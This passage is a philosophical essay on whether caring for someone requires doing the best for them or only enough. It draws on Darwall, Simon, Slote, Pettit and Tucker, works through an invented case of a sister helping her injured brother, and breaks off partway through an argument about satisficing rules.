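# Doing the best for someone or doing enough: maximizing, satisficing and over-optimizing in the care of another person

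## Caring about a person and promoting their interests

Anyone who cares about another person has some reason to promote that person's interests. Philosophers disagree about how much good a carer should aim for. Some think genuine concern requires maximizing, which means aiming for the best result the carer can bring about. Others think satisficing is sufficient, which means giving help that is good enough even when better help is possible. Parents, nurses, guardians and friends all have to choose between these policies, as do designers who want an AI assistant to do its users good.

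People who try to do the most for someone sometimes leave that person worse off than if they had done less, because the help becomes too much or because they were trying to improve a poor measure of how the person is doing.

### What is good for someone and what they want

A person's welfare, also called their well-being or interests, is how well their life goes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of goodness with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but that doesn't settle whether giving was good for the donor.

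Preferences are easier to observe than welfare, which is roughly why economists adopted them as a substitute. Pleasure and pain are private, but people's choices reveal preferences that an economist can rank and even price. Desire theories in philosophy go further and hold that a person is better off to the extent that they get what they want.

The simplest desire theory counts only a person's present desires. The encyclopedia describes an angry adolescent who momentarily wants to shoot himself to get back at his mother for keeping him from a nightclub. Getting what he wants would plainly not be good for him. A broader version of the theory counts all the desires of a whole life. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a powerful craving every morning, with a free and endless supply. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires, but that is no reason to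 start. A third version gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. The difficulty here is an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. He would rather stay a monk than work outside as a cook or gardener, but he has no conception of those other lives, and one of them might suit him better. The next version therefore counts what he would want if he knew all the facts.

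By this stage, the theory is far from equating a person's welfare with what they happen to want today. A carer needs to accept only that the two can differ, and a desire theorist can accept this too.

Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If realizing a value were the same as benefiting from it, self-sacrifice would be possible only through weakness of will, since acting on one's values could never leave a person worse off on balance. Yet parents work for things that will benefit their children decades after the parents are dead. Darwall also describes a depressed man who would rather sleep than go out with friends. The man agrees that going out would be better for him but asks why that should matter, because he doesn't think he is worth the trouble.

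Darwall proposes that what is good for a person is whatever one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them. This looks circular if caring means wanting someone's good. He answers that care is a real psychological state, which people can recognize and refer to without first defining it. The proposal allows people who all care about someone to disagree about what is good for that person. Suppose a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold only 12. Two of his friends could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him.

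These points do not imply that a carer should overrule anyone. Overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good is paternalism, which needs a separate defence. According to the encyclopedia entry, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold an exacting view of what makes a life go well and still accept a strict ban on interfering with other people's lives. In practice, promoting a person's welfare and respecting their values often conflict little. Darwall thinks that helping someone realize their values is almost always a significant part of advancing their welfare.

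### Caring about someone and acting for their good

To care about a person is to want things to go well for them for their own sake. Darwall shows that someone can want another person's good without caring about that person. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money for itself because they have long associated it with the things it buys. A desire for another person's good could arise in the same accidental way, or on a whim. If things went badly for the other person, someone with only that desire would feel frustrated, while someone who cared would feel sad on their behalf.

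Promoting a person's welfare differs from caring about them because it is a matter of what one does. A competent nurse can do it for a patient she feels nothing about. It is harder to say whether care can exist without any wish to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) reports the philosopher David Velleman's case of a troublemaking relative whom one loves but has no wish to see or to benefit. Neera Badhwar, also a philosopher, points out that love can outlast the death of the loved person, when benefit is no longer possible. According to the entry, a desire to help the relative is still there but is outweighed by a stronger desire to avoid him, and a desire to benefit the dead becomes a mere wish. Whether or not this is right about love, it fits care well, since a carer may want good things for someone and be unable to provide any of them.

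Kyla Ebels-Duggan worries that if love consists in finding out what is good for someone and then bringing it about, the lover may thwart the loved person's own efforts whenever those look harmful. She finds that demeaning because it treats the other person as a passive recipient. Defenders of the concern view answer that promoting someone's welfare normally requires promoting their autonomy, though some add that paternalism can occasionally be a proper expression of love.

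We cannot tell how much one person should do for another just from the fact that she cares about him. In the 1980s, Michael Slote and Philip Pettit disagreed about whether care by its nature aims at the best for someone.

### Two procedures for choosing

A maximizer lists every option, works out what each would lead to, and picks the one with the highest score. The economist Herbert Simon explained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the chooser must put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each option will produce or how probable each result is. He saw no evidence that people make such computations in choices of any complexity.

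His alternative, which later writers call satisficing, needs much less:

1. Set an aspiration level, the point at which a result counts as satisfactory.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first that reaches the level, and stop.

In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. If offers of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000 were to arrive in that order, the seller would turn down the first, accept the second and never hear the third. Simon grants that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 if both offers came at once, but offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He adds that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation anyway if extra money matters less as the price rises.

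The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, so a seller who initially expects too much will eventually find an acceptable offer. A chooser can also set several levels at once. Someone comparing jobs might accept only one that meets their minimum standards for salary, climate and pleasant work. They then don't have to decide how much sunshine is worth a thousand dollars. A carer has the same difficulty in weighing someone's comfort against their independence.

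The saving in effort can be enormous. Simon tried a search of this general kind on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Stopping at an offer that is good enough can also serve a maximizing goal. In an appendix, Simon considers a seller who knows the probability of every future offer and wants the highest expected price. This seller, too, should set an acceptance price each day and take the highest offer above it. The right acceptance price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting later acceptance prices equally well. A seller who doesn't know the probabilities starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it in light of the offers.

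How well satisficing performs depends on what the chooser can know. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and found two separate traditions. Where the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. But it can beat far more elaborate methods when some outcomes are unforeseeable or there are too many options for anyone to compute the best. Looking after a person is usually the second kind of situation, because nobody knows, for example, how likely each possible course of a brother's recovery is.

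Philosophers who write about satisficing often have a starker case in mind, in which someone knows all the options and which is best, but chooses a lesser one because it is good enough. Simon's arguments about limited knowledge and scarce time do not support that choice, so any justification for it must come from ethics.

### Wanting, owing and deciding

The question "Should a carer do the best for someone?" combines at least three questions: what the carer should want for the person, what the carer is obliged to do, and how the carer should decide in practice.

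In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the maximizing and satisficing versions of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that tell people to promote good outcomes, answer different questions. On his view, there is always most reason to do what would be best, but he suggests tying obligation to blame, so that an act is wrong when it is bad enough to warrant resentment or guilt. Falling slightly short of the best does not warrant either, and he compares reacting that way to getting worked up over a lost penny in Utopia. An act can therefore be well below the best available and still meet a person's obligations, even though there is more reason to do something better.

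The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism*, which Chappell co-wrote, describes a case in which Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at even greater sacrifice. Ideally she would save all 1,000, but a theory that calls saving 999 wrong, just like saving nobody, misses what matters most in the case. Calling both rescues right, without saying more, would hide the reason to save one more person.

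The chapter also distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which a person uses to decide what to do. Someone who believes the right act is the one with the best consequences would still be foolish to trace every consequence of buying one breakfast cereal rather than another. Similarly, a golfer doesn't calculate forces before a shot, though the laws of physics determine where the ball goes.

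Utilitarian conclusions don't automatically apply to caring for someone, because utilitarians are concerned with everybody's welfare taken together, while a carer attends to one person in particular. The distinction between what someone aims for, what they owe and how they choose still applies. A daughter can consistently want her father to recover completely, owe him much less than whatever would make that most likely, and choose the first physiotherapist with decent references. Evidence for simple decision rules, such as the research that Artinger and colleagues review, is therefore little help in determining how much she owes him.

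### Too much help and too much attention to the score

Over-helping is giving someone more help than benefits them. A man recovering from cancer treatment, interviewed for *Perspectives of Esophageal Cancer Survivors on Diagnosis, Treatment, and Recovery*, said that whenever he took a brush out to sweep the garden path, his partner came and took it off him. This made him think he was never going to get better. He wanted to do more for himself, so he waited until she had gone into town. His partner was doing too much for him, though neither of them was using a measure of anything.

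Proxy over-optimization means pushing a measurable stand-in for welfare, such as a rating or a survey score, so hard that the number keeps rising while actual welfare falls. Sleep trackers provide an example, though here people are looking after themselves. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* defines orthosomnia as an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect sleep as the tracking device defines it. Pham (2026) explains in *Orthosomnia* that sleep depends partly on not trying. Pursuing a perfect night may therefore add monitoring, effort and worry about ordinary variation. A wearer might give up evenings with friends and lie anxiously still until his morning score improves. If he is also more tired and more miserable, the higher score no longer reflects the benefit he wanted from the tracker. Trackers don't affect everyone this way, and *Development of a scale for measuring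 orthosomnia* reports evidence of both good and bad effects.

The two faults need different corrections. The partner with the sweeping brush needs to do less, while the man with the tracker might need to look at something other than the score. Pursuing the same score less intensely may or may not be enough.

### Ana and Ben

One invented case is enough to compare rules about how much to do for someone. Ben is recovering from an injury and has already arranged his own care. His sister Ana can leave that arrangement alone or do one of three other things. Each option has one score for its benefit to Ben and another for its burden on Ana, meaning the welfare she loses or the effort of will she needs to help.

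| Ana's option | Benefit to Ben | Burden to Ana |
|---|---:|---:|
| Let Ben's own arrangement run | 80 | 0 |
| Replace it with a worse one of hers | 60 | 0 |
| Drive him to therapy each week | 90 | 10 |
| Move in and manage everything | 100 | 60 |

The numbers are made up, and later sections apply different rules to them. They represent Ben's welfare rather than his preferences, assuming that Ana has judged correctly how each option would turn out. Ben might hate the idea of Ana moving in, even though that option has the highest number.

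Replacing Ben's arrangement leaves him 20 points worse off and does not reduce Ana's burden. This is a gratuitous shortfall, meaning a worse result for the person, chosen even though a better one would have burdened nobody more. Driving him to therapy gains him 10 points over his own arrangement and burdens Ana by 10. Moving in gains him another 10 and burdens her by a further 50.

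## Whether caring about someone means seeking the best for them

If Ana replaced Ben's arrangement with a worse one of her own, he would still get some care, and perhaps enough, but it would be odd to say that she did it because she cared about him. Whether care itself rules out the choice depends on what a person who cares ought to want. Darwall defines a person's good in these terms, as whatever one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them.

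### Wanting each benefit and wanting the most

The definition applies to each benefit separately. If company is good for Ben, anyone who cares about him ought to want him to have it, and the same goes for walking without pain. Darwall compares this with the rule that someone who has a goal must either take the necessary means to it or give up the goal. A woman who says she cares about her brother but is indifferent to whether he recovers is inconsistent in much the same way as someone who intends to catch a train but won't leave the house.

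The comparison rules out indifference, but it doesn't settle how much Ana must do for Ben. A means can be indispensable only to a definite end, such as Ben walking again by spring. Ben's good is not definite in that way, because Ana can serve it a little or a lot.

Someone who drops an end no longer needs to take the means to it, but Ana can't cancel her reasons to help Ben by ceasing to care about him. In caring, she takes him to be worth caring about, and if he is, he remains so when her feelings cool. So she can't argue that, because she cares only a little, a little help is enough.

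Getting from here to maximizing requires a comparative version of the theory, on which one outcome is better for Ben than another if Ana ought to prefer it for him insofar as she cares about him. She should then prefer 100 for Ben to 90, 90 to 80, and 80 to 60, and further benefits never stop being worth wanting. The original definition nearly guarantees this, because extra comfort that Ana had no reason to want for Ben, even insofar as she cared about him, would not count as good for him.

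But "ought to want" has a weaker reading. Darwall also describes a person's good as what it makes sense, or is justified, to want for them, and he treats the formulations as equivalent. That may be harmless in defining welfare, but the difference matters a good deal when the question is how much a carer must want. It could make sense for Ana to want the last ten points for Ben without her being at fault if she didn't. On the weaker reading, the theory gives every benefit some weight but allows a carer to be satisfied with less than the most.

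Historically, thinkers moved easily from caring about people to maximizing their good. Darwall notes that Francis Hutcheson, who first stated the principle of the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers in English, based it on universal benevolence. But Hutcheson was asking what morality requires towards everyone, and benevolence towards one person leaves out other kinds of reasons, including some that concern that person.

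Respect is one of these. Darwall gives the example of a father whose toddler doesn't want his broccoli. The refusal matters to the father only as a sign of how unpleasant eating it would be. Once the child is a competent adult, what he wants matters in its own right, and a father who still considers only his son's good is being paternalistic. We can think that a friend's habits are bad for her and also think it wrong to put undue pressure on her to change. So a carer may want the best for someone and be right not to do what would bring it about.

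How much a carer can want for someone depends on what makes a life go well, and the definition doesn't settle that. Wolf (2006), in *Deconstructing welfare*, points out that Darwall's account of what welfare is and his account of what it contains are logically independent. According to the second, the best life is one of activities in which a person appreciates things of real worth, such as music or raising children. A carer could accept the definition but think that welfare is simply contentment, and would then have much less left to want for a contented person.

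### Love as concern and love as an urge to help

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt comes close to equating love with concern for someone's good. A review of his book *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that love is chiefly a disinterested concern for the existence of what one loves and for what is good for it, meaning that the lover seeks the other's good for its own sake. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* sets out three more features: love is for a particular person, the lover identifies with that person, and love is not a matter of choice.

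Frankfurt thinks love is more a matter of the will than of feelings or opinions. To love someone is to have fairly stable motives that shape what one prefers and limit what one will do. Darwall thinks a carer sees the other person as worth caring about. For Frankfurt, love need not respond to any value the lover has noticed, and the person becomes valuable to the lover because the lover loves them.

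None of this requires the lover to maximize, because "disinterested" describes why someone helps, and a person can help for entirely unselfish reasons while aiming at a modest result. Other definitions do address how much good the lover seeks. Alan Soble wrote that a lover wishes the best for the loved person and acts, as far as he or she is able, to pursue the good for them. His wording applies "the best" only to the wish. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, included in love a desire to advance the other person's good as that person's own rational self-love would require. If a rational person can be content with enough for herself, someone who loves her in Rawls's sense needn't seek more for her.

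Frankfurt's claim about identification is the riskiest part of his account for a carer. He treats Agamemnon as sacrificing himself when he sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia, because he identified with her. Whiting (2025) challenges this reading and prefers accounts, such as Aristotle's and Iris Murdoch's, in which the loved person remains distinct from the lover and valuable in their own right. A sister who thinks of Ben's recovery as partly her own could easily mistake her idea of a good recovery for his.

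David Velleman, whose example of a troublesome relative showed how love might exist without any wish to help, objects to the whole approach. *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, by Stern and Watts, quotes his claim that someone whose love consisted of urges to care, share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". He thinks he promotes his children's interests almost daily, but he doesn't see himself as an agent of the interests of his parents, brothers and friends, though he would do them a favour if they asked.

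Velleman concludes that love is directed at a person but has no aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks love responds to the same dignity that calls for respect. Respect stops us from using a person merely as a means. Love also lowers our emotional defences, so that what happens to the person can affect us. Sympathy and a wish to help usually follow, but they are effects of love rather than part of it.

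Velleman's description of the interfering lover is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Someone can want a friend's life to go as well as possible without repeatedly feeling an urge to act on it. The encyclopedia entry suggests treating the concern as a readiness to notice when help is needed, which fits Velleman's relations with his own friends rather well. On this view, wanting the best for a person doesn't commit anyone to look for further ways to benefit them.

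Stern and Watts try to keep the aim of seeking the best for someone while avoiding interference in that person's life. They draw on Søren Kierkegaard and the twentieth-century Danish thinker K. E. Løgstrup, who both begin from the fact that people depend on one another. Løgstrup thought we never deal with another person without having some part of their life in our hands, even if it is only a passing mood. He held that we must use the power this gives us for their good, caring for their life in the way that "best serves the other".

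In context, Løgstrup uses "best" mainly to specify whom the power must serve, though the word could be taken as a demand to maximize. A doctor who chooses a treatment because it is convenient for her fails his test, however well the treatment turns out. It is less obvious that a doctor fails it by choosing a very good treatment over a slightly better one, and Slote and Pettit disagree about choices of that kind.

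### The hotel manager and the warrior

In 1984 Slote and Pettit published opposing papers under the same title, *Satisficing Consequentialism*. Slote wanted to show that a person can knowingly do less good for others than she could, even when doing more would require no extra sacrifice, and still act acceptably.

His main example is the manager of a resort hotel. Late one evening, a car breaks down outside, and the family in it can't afford a room. The manager offers them a free cabin. She goes down the list of empty cabins and gives them the first one that is in good repair and large enough. She stops there because the cabin is good enough, not because she has worked out that looking for a better one would be more trouble than it was worth. She could also send them a special dinner, but she decides not to because they are already well provided for.

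In the other example, a dying warrior gets one wish, and he wishes for his family to be comfortably well off. He could just as easily have wished for them to be as well off as possible.

Neither the warrior nor the manager can justify doing less than the best on the usual ground that the best would be too much of a burden on the helper. The warrior would give up nothing more by making a grander wish. The manager would lose a little time by reading the rest of the list, but Slote stipulates that this isn't her reason for stopping, and we can remove even that delay by supposing that the keys to a decent cabin and a better one hang side by side. If she may take the key to the decent cabin, it is because a decent cabin is enough.

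In a related example from Slote about looking after oneself, someone who has had a good lunch turns down an afternoon snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. Most people see nothing irrational in that. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, cites Slote's examples in support of his view that stopping at a fixed level of good is attractive if the good is subjective, as happiness is. He warns that a principle can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another. For example, Friedrich Nietzsche wanted society to maximize the excellence of its most excellent members. We can at least understand how someone might want that, but maximizing the happiness of the happiest people has no appeal. A carer who thinks a good life consists in happiness may therefore find it easier to stop at enough than one who thinks it consists in achievement.

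Even if the snack example works, it doesn't directly apply to the manager. The person who skips the snack gives up their own pleasure, whereas the manager decides that other people will go without dinner.

### Pettit's reply

Pettit accepts that satisficing is often sensible. He denies that an option's being good enough can by itself justify choosing it over one that the chooser ranks higher. Applied to the two keys, the argument runs as follows:

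1. The manager ranks the better cabin above the decent one, because the family would be more comfortable there.
2. Whatever makes her rank it higher is also a reason to choose it.
3. She explains her choice of the decent cabin by saying that it is good enough.
4. The better cabin is good enough too, so her explanation gives no reason to choose the decent one instead.
5. Unless she has some other reason, she is choosing what she herself ranks lower, which is irrational.

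The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. "It's good enough" would be a fine answer to someone who thought the cabin was unfit for a family, but not to someone who is offering the other key.

Pettit also argues that there can be good reasons to satisfice, because of what the practice does for the person who adopts it. Taking the first satisfactory option makes decisions easier, and a person who habitually does so may develop a moderate character. These benefits are by-products of the habit, and a person can't get them by aiming at them in each choice. If the manager calculated at every cabin whether the ease of taking it outweighed the chance of finding a better one, she would lose that ease. Similarly, someone who accepts less each time in order to become moderate is still maximizing, with moderation as the goal. So these benefits are reasons only for a settled habit, which would lead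 the manager to take the first decent cabin without calculating.

A maximizer can accept all of this. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, describes a later argument by Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan that someone whose ultimate aim is to do as much good as possible may succeed only if she learns to aim at what is good enough for its own sake. Her habit is sincere, but it is justified because it produces more good over a lifetime.

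The by-product argument helps justify how the manager handles the list of cabins, but it does little to justify withholding the dinner. When she is working through a list, a habit of stopping at a good enough option saves her attention for the next problem. By the time she considers the dinner, she already knows the family would be better off with it. She has nothing left to search for, and it is hard to see how keeping it from them would improve her character. The warrior is in a similar position, and a good habit would benefit him even less because he is dying.

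### Sympathy with people who want only enough

Slote's other reply is that some people are content with enough, and someone in sympathy with them need not desire their greatest possible well-being, because they don't desire it for themselves. If the warrior's wife and children value a comfortable life and have no interest in a magnificent one, his wish for their comfort makes more sense, because it is considerate of what they want.

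The warrior's wish has several possible explanations, and only some involve wanting less than the best for anyone. The family might get nothing from greater wealth, or might quarrel over it. Being comfortably well off would then be best for them, and the warrior would be maximizing their welfare, though not their money. Or more wealth might improve their lives even though they wouldn't choose it. The warrior would then have to decide whether to go by their welfare or by what they would choose.

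Darwall distinguishes empathy, which means imagining how things look from another person's point of view, from sympathy, which means seeing the person as someone who cares about them would. When we empathize with a man in deep depression, we imagine his sense that he is worthless, but when we sympathize with him, he and his welfare seem important. A moderate person isn't depressed and usually has a much better claim to know what suits them, but asking for little doesn't by itself show that those who care about them should want little for them. On Darwall's view, the warrior might wish his family had more but hold back out of respect for the life they prefer.

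Rawls's formula is more favorable to Slote's view, since it measures a lover's concern by what the loved person's own rational self-love would require. A family's moderation therefore affects what someone who loves them should seek for them. The two views can support the same wish, but they differ over whether the warrior has any reason to regret that his family will not have more.

In Slote's story, the hotel manager can't use this defence. She has just met the family and knows nothing of how they feel about special dinners, so she has decided on her own authority what is enough for them. She may be content with a plain cabin and a sandwich herself, but that doesn't make the family moderate too. On Stern and Watts's reading, Kierkegaard's version of loving one's neighbour as oneself doesn't excuse her either. Kierkegaard thinks people should care for others and for themselves in the same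 way, but this means caring for oneself as just one more neighbour. It doesn't allow people to treat their own tastes as the measure for others.

She could put this right by offering the dinner. If the parents said that they had eaten and only wanted to sleep, sending nothing would be considerate. The family would still get the same cabin and no dinner, but the parents would have made the decision. Carers can't always ask. A parent can't consult a newborn, and a guardian may have to rely on what someone said before an illness. But they can at least look for evidence of what the person would accept before deciding what is good enough for them.

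This doesn't mean the manager wronged anyone. She gave a family she didn't know a free cabin for the night, and Chappell holds that an act can fall short of the best without deserving blame. One can think that she met her obligations and still think that her concern for the family was limited.

### Tucker's defence of aiming at enough

Tucker thinks most defenders of satisficing, including Slote, have been defending something else. He considers only fully informed choices, in which people can still take less than the best in two quite different ways.

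One is motivated submaximization, in which a person aims at as much good as possible but accepts less because of a competing consideration. Tucker describes several familiar considerations of this kind. A person might favour her family over a larger benefit to strangers, or refuse to violate someone's rights for the sake of a better result. Two goods might be incommensurable, meaning no common measure shows which option is better overall. Ana could face this if one treatment did most for Ben's comfort and another did most for his independence. There might also be no best option.

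The other way is true satisficing. The person aims to reach a certain level of good, not to get as much as possible. They hold this aim purely for its own sake and take a lesser option because it achieves the aim. Pettit and Brennan's habitual satisficer doesn't qualify, since her ultimate aim is to do as much good as possible. Slote's moderate person doesn't qualify either, in Tucker's reading. Slote came to say that such a person always has a reason to choose the best, but that not needing any more can compete with that reason.

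If the manager would like to do as much as she can for the family but thinks their lack of need weighs against it, she is a motivated submaximizer. If all she ever wanted was to see them decently housed, she is a true satisficer. Only in the second case does the acceptability of her choice depend entirely on whether a good enough outcome is sufficient.

Tucker breaks the main argument against true satisficing, which is close to Pettit's, into two premises. The first is that when one option is better than another, we have some reason to choose it. The second is that when we have a reason to choose one option over another, we may choose the other only if something counts against that reason. Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second.

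He does so by distinguishing two kinds of strength a reason can have. A reason with requiring strength makes it wrong, or irrational, to choose otherwise unless something outweighs it. The pain of an operation is this kind of reason against having it, and if the pain would be severe, only something like saving one's life would justify the operation. A reason with justifying strength makes a choice acceptable without necessarily making the alternatives unacceptable. The pleasure of a snack justifies eating it, unless eating it would leave one's hungry child with nothing.

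Tucker then proposes a principle he calls Asymmetry. The fact that an option is better always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only below the level at which things are good enough. Above that level, a person choosing between 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being may take either.

The person who takes 9,000,000 units still has a very good reason for doing so, which is the value of those units. That value isn't a reason against the larger option, which contains the same units and one more. Tucker compares this with a crude utilitarian's choice between giving 50 units to Joe and giving 50 units to Jack. The value of 50 units justifies either choice, and in justifying one it justifies passing over the other. He uses the comparison to answer Bradley's objection that choosing the lesser option would be gratuitous. The choice is also coherent, because someone who aims to have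 at least 9,000,000 units gets what they want.

This is a good answer to the charge that satisficing makes no sense. Pettit's argument needs the premise that an option's being better always counts towards a requirement to choose it, and Tucker is right that critics have mostly taken this for granted. He says the best defence he has found is Shelly Kagan's remark that it is hard to imagine reasons that justify an act without requiring it. Darwall obscures the same issue when he moves between "ought to want" and "makes sense to want". Tucker shows that Asymmetry is coherent, but he leaves open whether it is true and acknowledges that he has no positive argument for satisficing.

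Tucker's view may not hold for carers. It is stated for a person choosing how well off to be, and it counts an option as good enough if that person would flourish. People may normally pass up benefits to themselves without having to explain why, but it is less clear that they may do the same with benefits to somebody else. Ana can't waive Ben's claim to the better cabin merely by deciding that he will flourish in the other one, though Ben could waive it himself.

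The example also makes the sacrifice very small, which may be why forgoing one unit in nine million seems harmless. But Asymmetry applies however wide the gap is. Suppose that both cabins would let Ben flourish, that the second would make his life twice as good, and that the keys are side by side. If Ana gives him the first, "he'll flourish anyway" sounds like a poor excuse. Tucker could reply that her behaviour is ungenerous but still permissible. If so, she can do what is permitted without doing what we would expect of someone who cares about him.

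### When every option has a better one

In all the cases so far, the carer has a best option. Philosophers have also considered cases without one. In one, a genie offers to give you any level of well-being you name, and there is no highest level. Suppose the genie instead lets Ana name a level for Ben, and Ben gets nothing if she doesn't answer.

Ana can't follow a rule of choosing an option only if no other is better, because a higher number is always better. Roy Sorensen concludes that any choice in such a case is irrational. Many others, including Slote, think Ana can rationally name some very high number. Tucker treats this as motivated submaximization, because she can want as much as possible for Ben and settle for less only because there is no highest number. The case therefore doesn't support aiming at enough for its own sake.

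Ana's case shows that care can't always require the best. Nor can it forbid every gratuitous shortfall, because whatever level Ana names, she could have given Ben more without burdening anyone. Such a prohibition makes sense only where some option has no better alternative. Care can still require her to answer, since silence is worse for Ben than any positive number. A stingy answer can also be a failure of care. Ana has no excuse for naming a level at which Ben would barely get by when she could have named countless levels at which he would flourish. If she names a level at which his life would be magnificent, her only fault is that she could have gone higher, which would be true of any answer.

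How Ana can choose depends on whether the benefits to Ben have a ceiling. If the options are worth 90, 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on, none is the best, but she can get as close to 100 as she likes. She could decide that a shortfall of less than a hundredth of a point doesn't matter. If the numbers rise without limit, there is no maximum to approach, so even someone who wants the most for Ben has to judge what kind of life would be good enough for him, and that threshold will be partly arbitrary.

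Always holding out for something better can produce the worst result. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves forever. On any given day it is better to wait, but someone who always waits never drinks it. Ana could make the same mistake in caring for Ben if treatments for his injury kept improving. Every year she would have a good reason to put off his treatment until the next, and if she always did, he would never get any.

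## Defining good enough by results

The simplest rules for deciding when help is good enough set a threshold for the result, regardless of how hard the carer had to work for it. Philosophers developed them as versions of satisficing consequentialism, on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough, mostly with strangers rather than relatives in mind. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, describes a well-off woman who can pay for her children's music lessons or send the money to an aid charity, where it would do far more good. If morality always requires the best result, paying for the lessons is wrong. Defenders of satisficing hoped that requiring only a good enough result would leave her some room for her own life.

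### A fixed level or a distance from the best

*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) states the two basic rules as their critic Ben Bradley formulated them. "Utility" here means the value of an act's results.

- The absolute rule: there is a number n such that an act is right if and only if its utility is at least n, or no alternative has more utility.
- The comparative rule: there is a number greater than zero, the allowed shortfall, such that an act is right if and only if its utility falls short of the best alternative's by no more than that number.

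Without its last clause, the absolute rule would make every option wrong if Ben were so badly hurt that nothing Ana did could bring him up to n. The comparative rule needs no such clause, because the best option always passes.

Thomas Hurka, who drew the distinction, states the comparative rule as a percentage in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*. A person must achieve a reasonable share of the largest improvement they could make. Suppose the absolute rule's threshold, n, is 50 and a reasonable share is 60 percent. If Ben is at 10 and Ana can raise him to 40 at most, the absolute rule requires her to get him to 40, while the comparative rule lets her stop at 28. If Ben is at 60 and she could raise him to 100, the absolute rule requires nothing of her, while the comparative rule requires her to get him to 84. So the absolute rule is stricter when the other person is badly off and more lenient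 when they are well off.

Hurka thinks this is the right pattern when the good is happiness. If someone could relieve all of a man's intense pain without any sacrifice, the comparative rule would let her relieve only part of it, which Hurka finds unacceptable. But he says that a bystander doesn't have to fetch a chocolate bar for someone who has had a good lunch, though she would have to help if that person were miserable. He doesn't extend this leniency to achievement. Bach or Einstein could have passed any ordinary threshold with a small effort, and it would be odd if their duty to develop their talents had ended there.

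The pain case counts strongly against the comparative rule, but a slightly different version also counts against the absolute rule. Suppose the helper has two free tablets. One would end the man's pain, and the other would leave him with a dull headache but reasonably content. The absolute rule allows her to give him the weaker one. The bystander example is persuasive partly because someone has to get up and fetch the chocolate. If that person were already holding a spare bar and about to throw it away, it would be strange not to offer it.

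### What the rules let Ana do

Ben's own arrangement is worth 80 to him, Ana's replacement 60, weekly drives to therapy 90, and her moving in 100. If his welfare is the only result that counts, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What Ana may do |
|---|---|
| Absolute, n = 50 | Any of the four |
| Absolute, n = 70 | Anything except replace his arrangement |
| Absolute, n = 95 | Only move in |
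| Comparative, allowed shortfall 40 | Any of the four |
| Comparative, allowed shortfall 20 | Anything except replace his arrangement |
| Comparative, allowed shortfall 10 | Drive him or move in |
| Comparative, allowed shortfall 5 | Only move in |

If n is 50, even the worst option passes. It also passes if the allowed shortfall is 40, because at 60 it is exactly 40 below the best. Under either rule, Ana is allowed to cancel the care Ben arranged and replace it with something worse for no reason.

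Counting Ana's welfare as well as his doesn't solve the problem. If we treat her burden as lost welfare on the same scale and subtract it, the totals are 80 for leaving his arrangement alone, 60 for replacing it, 80 for driving him and 40 for moving in. The replacement still passes both rules, though it is her most pointless option. Moving in is her most generous option, but it now fails the absolute rule, which was meant to be lenient, because 40 is below 50 and isn't the best total.

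A tighter threshold can give the right results for this table, because setting n at 70, or the allowed shortfall at 20, rules out only the replacement. But suppose that Ana decides to drive Ben to therapy and can choose between two clinics the same distance away, one that would bring him to 90 and one that would bring him to 82. Both settings let her choose the worse clinic, even though Ben loses 8 points and she gains nothing.

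Shrinking the allowed shortfall limits how much Ana can waste in a single choice. With a limit of 10, choosing the worse clinic breaks the rule, but she could still move in and cook meals Ben dislikes when the ones he likes are no more trouble, as long as this left him no more than 10 points worse off. The rule forbids all such waste only when the limit is zero, and then it requires the best. Small losses can also add up, because the rule applies to each act separately. Someone who makes a hundred choices for another person could waste a point in each without breaking it.

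Tightening the rule also excludes the wrong options. With a limit of 10, Ana is no longer allowed to leave Ben's decent arrangement alone. With a limit of 5, she has to move in, which burdens her by 50 points more than the weekly drives would and gains him only another 10.

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that the problem arises because the value of a result is a poor guide to how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold lets people skip nearly effortless acts that would do enormous good, while a high one requires them to take on heavy burdens for slight improvements. Weber concludes that no threshold can solve this.

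### From wasted benefits to murder

In 2006, Bradley argued that satisficing rules in general permit people to prevent a better outcome without good reason. Slater explains in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that Bradley considered many ways of measuring "good enough", including how close a result comes, as a proportion, to the best one and how good it is for each individual affected.

We can see why measures of this kind all fail by constructing a case against any of them:

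1. Take a rule that sometimes permits less than the best because of the results alone.
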